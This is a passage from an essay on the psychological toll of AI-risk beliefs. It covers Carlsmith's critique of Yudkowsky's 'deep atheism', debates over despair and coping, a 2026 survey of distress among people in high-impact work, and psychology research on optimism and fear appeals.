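The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what outlook makes this vigilance seem natural. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), he calls the rejection of a perfectly good, all-powerful God "shallow atheism". Deep atheism also mistrusts Nature and bare intelligence. In nature, some wasp larvae eat caterpillars from the inside, and old elephants starve once their last teeth fall out. On this view, intelligence need not make a species kind. In a story by Yudkowsky, an advanced alien species eats its own suffering children and still approves of this after careful thought.

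Yudkowsky also mistrusts parents, teachers, scientific traditions and his own community. He has written that breaking with his parents' religion destroyed his basic trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until they lose that trust.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often mixes two ideas. The first, which is close to the argument of *Beyond the Reach of God*, is that an honest reasoner can't rule out a possibility for being too horrible. The second is a set of claims about how far particular things deserve trust, and these need evidence. A careful person could investigate and find that their parents are sane, their civilisation is competent and they are 99.3% likely to be fine. Constant vigilance also takes effort that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify. Deep atheism therefore goes beyond the absence of a guarantee to a judgment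 about what the world is like.

Carlsmith also disputes a saying popular among rationalists, that people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it. He points out that enduring a fact is not the same as enduring the knowledge of it, and that knowledge has broken some people. He didn't think AI risk affected him much from day to day, but when he talks to people who aren't worried and briefly sees the world as they do, he sometimes feels relief from a background tension he hadn't noticed.

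In the final essay of the same series, Carlsmith defends much of this attitude. He admires the seriousness of not pretending that things are easier or prettier than they are. He also values calling bad things simply bad, without looking for hidden meaning in them. His example is what Yudkowsky wrote in anger after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, which Carlsmith thinks may be the best thing Yudkowsky has written.

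Carlsmith then separates trust in reality from love, reverence, loyalty and forgiveness, which he thinks people can feel while facing the world's horrors. In Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, angels tell a man dying of AIDS that death would be a mercy. He has little reason to trust the universe, but he asks for more life anyway. If Carlsmith is right, someone could agree with Yudkowsky about how little protection people have and still not feel at war with the world.

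### "You will be OK"

In December 2025, at Raymond Arnold's request, Yudkowsky explained how he copes. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* gives three methods, though he does not expect many people to be able to copy them. The oldest is a distaste for drama. As a writer, he finds a character who goes mad because the world is ending too predictable, and he chooses not to become one. He also reminds himself that "it's not about me". He once met someone who believed they had been about to build a general AI and then agonised over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because this person had found a new way to make the story about themselves.

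His remaining method is to decide to stay sane. He tries not to tell himself that some breakdown is the natural response to bad news, since people often do what they expect themselves to do. He calls sanity a skill issue, meaning there is hope of solving it, not that anyone should feel bad for having failed so far. He makes an exception for brain chemistry problems, where medication may work better than clearer thinking.

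Arnold thanked Yudkowsky and said that similar advice had helped him be less melodramatic. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had skipped the hard part, which was telling people what to do as well as what to avoid. People whose sense of purpose depends on leaving a mark on the world, the commenter argued, may no longer know what a sane response would be. Another critic noticed Yudkowsky's contempt for the journalists who ask how he is coping, and suggested that some of them might have been offering him a real chance to influence the debate.

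Later that month Parv, a young man who works on AI safety, published "Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse". Many readers who shared his grief responded. A 21-year-old who had been through depression warned him about burnout and recommended learning calm from meditation teachers and coaches, not from Yudkowsky. Parv answered that he felt happy most days and that the post sounded more depressed than he intended. He also worried that feeling deeply okay might lead people to believe, without good reason, that everything would be okay.

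The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* out of concern for young readers. He argues that if there is some probability of doom that you can't control, it is best to concentrate on the rest, as Americans and Russians did under the threat of nuclear war. In his view, governments and companies should worry about a catastrophe unless its probability is close to zero, but individuals should spend most of their time not worrying unless it is close to one. On 1 January 2026 he added that the title was partly a prediction, since he thought AI would most likely improve most people's lives enormously, and partly a working hypothesis for daily life, but not a guarantee.

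Several readers replied that a working hypothesis can be useful without that being a reason to state it as fact. Another pointed out that people avoid smoking and wear seat belts because of outcomes far less likely than 50%. Barak had already recommended such sensible precautions, but people can't make every choice based on a working hypothesis. Someone deciding whether to put family before career for the next few years may reasonably choose differently if their P(doom) is 5% than if it is 60%.

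A MIRI employee thought Barak had misunderstood what young people fear. Even without extinction, the employee argued, they have to choose careers while experts contradict each other about which jobs will exist, and most could not easily recover from a wrong guess. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of the worry, and perhaps not the most important part. Another young reader compared him to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach that they will survive a tsunami. He agreed that his position was comfortable, but said it would protect him from extinction no better than a two-inch mound of sand.

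A commenter who thought AI more likely than not to kill everyone said that deeply feeling that danger made them much worse at preventing it. Parv replied that people can take it to heart and still be productive, happy and sane. Barak said they all agreed, and added that this was "definitely easier for me, given that I believe things are likely to be OK".

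## What is known about distress among people who do this work

The dispute over despair rests mostly on what individual readers said about themselves. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, ran a survey to gather broader evidence. He presented it that July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

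### The 2026 survey

Each question received about 60 to 110 answers because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. They worked on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and other causes, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI.

His team showed people a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced. The median respondent chose six.

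| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said that these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few people seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, and most were struggling but still able to work.

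The most common complaints also occur in many other demanding jobs. Hopelessness and fear of death, which are closest to the subject of *Beyond the Reach of God*, were much less common. Only about 9% of respondents mentioned death when describing their challenges in their own words.

A figure like 29% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points either way even if the 80 people had been chosen at random, and they weren't. Clearer Thinking posted an invitation on the EA Forum for people willing to answer questions about the "psychological challenges" of high-impact work, including people who had left it. Those who had struggled had more reason to reply, which would raise the rates, but the rates would also be too low if people were too burnt out to read the forum and missed the invitation.

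### From excitement to constant alarm

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the episode, also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a common pattern in which learning about the risks can be thrilling at first. Rodriguez remembered the excitement of discovering something true and important that few people took seriously. Later, some people feel a constant, low-level sense of emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel that the situation is too urgent for them to slow down. Some alternate between frantic work and collapse, and others come to feel that nothing they do matters.

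This resembles Valentine's account of doom talk as a kind of addiction. But therapists see only people who seek help, so their reports don't show how many workers go through these stages.

Like Valentine, Greenberg thought fear suits only short emergencies, and he argued that constant alarm harms the work as well as the worker's health. An athlete who cares only about winning an Olympic medal still takes days off, because training at full intensity every day leads to injury.

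Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a fear, but someone who has studied existential risk has usually done this already and still finds the danger real. Greenberg preferred a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns that doesn't require people to stop believing in the danger. They imagine that they can set their own level of fear with a dial. Although Rodriguez had felt that intense fear was proportionate to the truth, she said she would turn her dial a long way down, but not to zero.

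He also explained why following every piece of bad news doesn't make people braver. A friend of his flies regularly but remains terrified, because he checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe when he has checked. Rodriguez pointed out that existential risks, unlike flights, may really be dangerous. Still, reading every headline about AI doesn't protect anyone from it.

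Most of this case rests on general psychology and comparisons, and the survey adds only people's own impressions of their effectiveness. The athlete comparison also assumes a long career. Someone who expects the decisive period to last a year or two might knowingly accept exhaustion at the end of it, but burning out after three months would mean missing most of it.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compared this to behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed patients resume activities they used to value without waiting until they feel like it. If he is right, a frightening essay should be easier to bear for a reader who can find something useful to do. In 2008 Yudkowsky could suggest little to most of his readers beyond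 donating.

### Is the subject to blame, or the job?

In an EA Forum discussion of Greenberg's survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether AI safety is unusually hard on people. Early-career academics report similar problems. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental-health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered cutting back or leaving. A review of nine studies covering 15,626 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%, while 29% in Greenberg's survey said they felt hopeless or depressed.

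Kelly Bene suspected that people in AI safety blame their distress on feeling responsible for the world's fate partly because that explanation is flattering. Long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status might account for much of the distress. If so, employers could use measures that universities have already studied instead of inventing special ones.

The comparison is rough because ticking a box for hopelessness is different from scoring above a clinical threshold. The same mismatch makes academics look much less anxious, with 17% in the review against 54% in the survey. Kelly Bene's figures show that this kind of distress is common outside AI safety, but not that the rates are equal.

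Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academics put up with poor pay, insecure jobs and too many candidates for each post, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those pressures, the commenter reasoned, the subject itself must be causing some of their distress. The commenter compared this to the trauma that people can develop from prolonged contact with others' suffering.

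Kelly Bene replied that many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs either. By one estimate, dedicated AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, while training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, had recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. In one group of 18 MATS fellows, three were unemployed five months after their funding extension ended.

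That 17% is only three people, and Kelly Bene acknowledged that nobody had published a proper census of the workforce. The reply still undermines the claim that AI safety lacks academia's insecurity, though, as Kelly Bene accepted, it doesn't rule out an extra burden from the subject.

Individual cases suggest that both explanations are partly right. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes several clients, with details changed, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*. Alex quits his job at an anti-ageing company because he expects advanced AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing anyway, and he wonders whether to bother flossing. Bella's therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational, which makes her more anxious. Ezra's problem is more ordinary, as every AI safety organisation he applies to turns him down and he has bills to pay.

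The effects of workload and subject matter can also be hard to separate within one workplace. Lee Won-ji (2026) relays a Financial Times report on the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced AI models, in the South Korean newspaper article *Are We Making a Monster?* Several of the institute's staff had taken leave or received counselling for mental-health reasons. Four people familiar with the situation pointed to the intense testing before each new model and to how quickly the models were improving.

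Some safety work is distressing for a reason unrelated to extinction. Red-teamers may spend all day trying to get AI systems to produce harmful material, such as descriptions of violence, so that developers can prevent it. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that employers should treat these testers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, and they look to other professions with similar demands for ways to protect them.

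None of this evidence shows whether reading *Beyond the Reach of God* causes distress. The survey had no comparison group, and the published results don't separate people by whether they had read the essay or how likely they think extinction is. Even if readers of the essay were more distressed, they might have been unhappy first and found that bleak writing matched their mood.

A first-person account shows how hard it can be to tell what causes distress among people drawn to this work. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes trying to enter AI safety early in their career, from a region with few contacts in the field. They had experienced depressive feelings and suicidal thoughts for many years, and had repeatedly mistaken signs of trouble for a lack of discipline. They also put off writing the post for about six months, partly because advanced AI seemed so close.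 A single survey would record someone like this as distressed without showing whether the distress began before their involvement in AI safety. To find out how Yudkowsky's essay affects readers, researchers would have to follow people from before they read it and compare them with similar people who never did.

### Do people need illusions?

Yudkowsky mentions in the essay that some people think optimism is necessary for mental health. Psychologists have studied this broader worry. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made the classic case for optimism in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), a review of earlier research. They argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about their future. They proposed that these mild illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

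Some of their evidence came from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and then estimated how much control it gave them over a green light. Depressed students were fairly accurate, while other students sometimes thought they had control when they had none.

Later research has weakened this finding. *Depressive Realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies and found only a tiny difference in accuracy between depressed and non-depressed people, with both groups leaning towards optimism. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the button experiment and did not reproduce the original result. So there is little reason to treat gloom as a sign of accurate judgment.

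The evidence on flattering self-images is more favourable to Taylor and Brown. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner et al., 2019) combined 299 samples, with nearly 127,000 people, and found that people with inflated self-images were on average more satisfied with life and less depressed. Strangers also liked them better, but people who knew them well did not. An earlier study, *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (Colvin, Block and Funder, 1995), compared young adults' views of themselves with the views of trained examiners or friends. It found that people who rated themselves too highly tended to have poorer social skills and to be less well adjusted.

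Thinking too highly of yourself is very different from believing that humanity can't die out. A researcher could accept that humanity can die out and still have a generous opinion of their own talents, and might even need one to attempt a problem as hard as alignment.

Research on expectations comes closer to the essay's subject. In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2020), David de Meza and Chris Dawson used 18 years of data to compare the financial expectations of about 1,600 people in Britain with their actual finances. People with realistic expectations had higher well-being than either optimists or pessimists, which counts against the idea that people need optimistic forecasts to be happy. But money troubles appear within a year or so and people can adjust to them, while nobody can check a forecast of extinction and then learn from the mistake.

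### Do frightening messages make people act?

Yudkowsky's essay is also a frightening message, although he wrote it for people who already had a reason to act. Researchers have run many experiments on such messages, often about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one.

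*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), an earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear changed behaviour most when combined with a convincing remedy. Strong fear without one produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the problem or avoiding the subject.

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk, because one person's actions make little visible difference. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented scientific facts about climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of many news stories. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention.

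The researchers also offered to plant a tree for each page of a tedious number-checking task that participants completed. None of the eleven interventions increased this effort, and several reduced it. Frightening people about the climate did make them more willing to share the message.

These results can't be applied directly to people who work on AI risk. The participants were mostly members of the public who saw one short message, and the researchers measured what they did minutes later. Alignment researchers have chosen the subject, may spend years on it and are often paid for it. The results are more relevant to a new reader of the essay who has to decide what to do next. If that reader sees no useful way to help, fear is more likely to make them talk about the danger or avoid thinking about it than to make them join the field.
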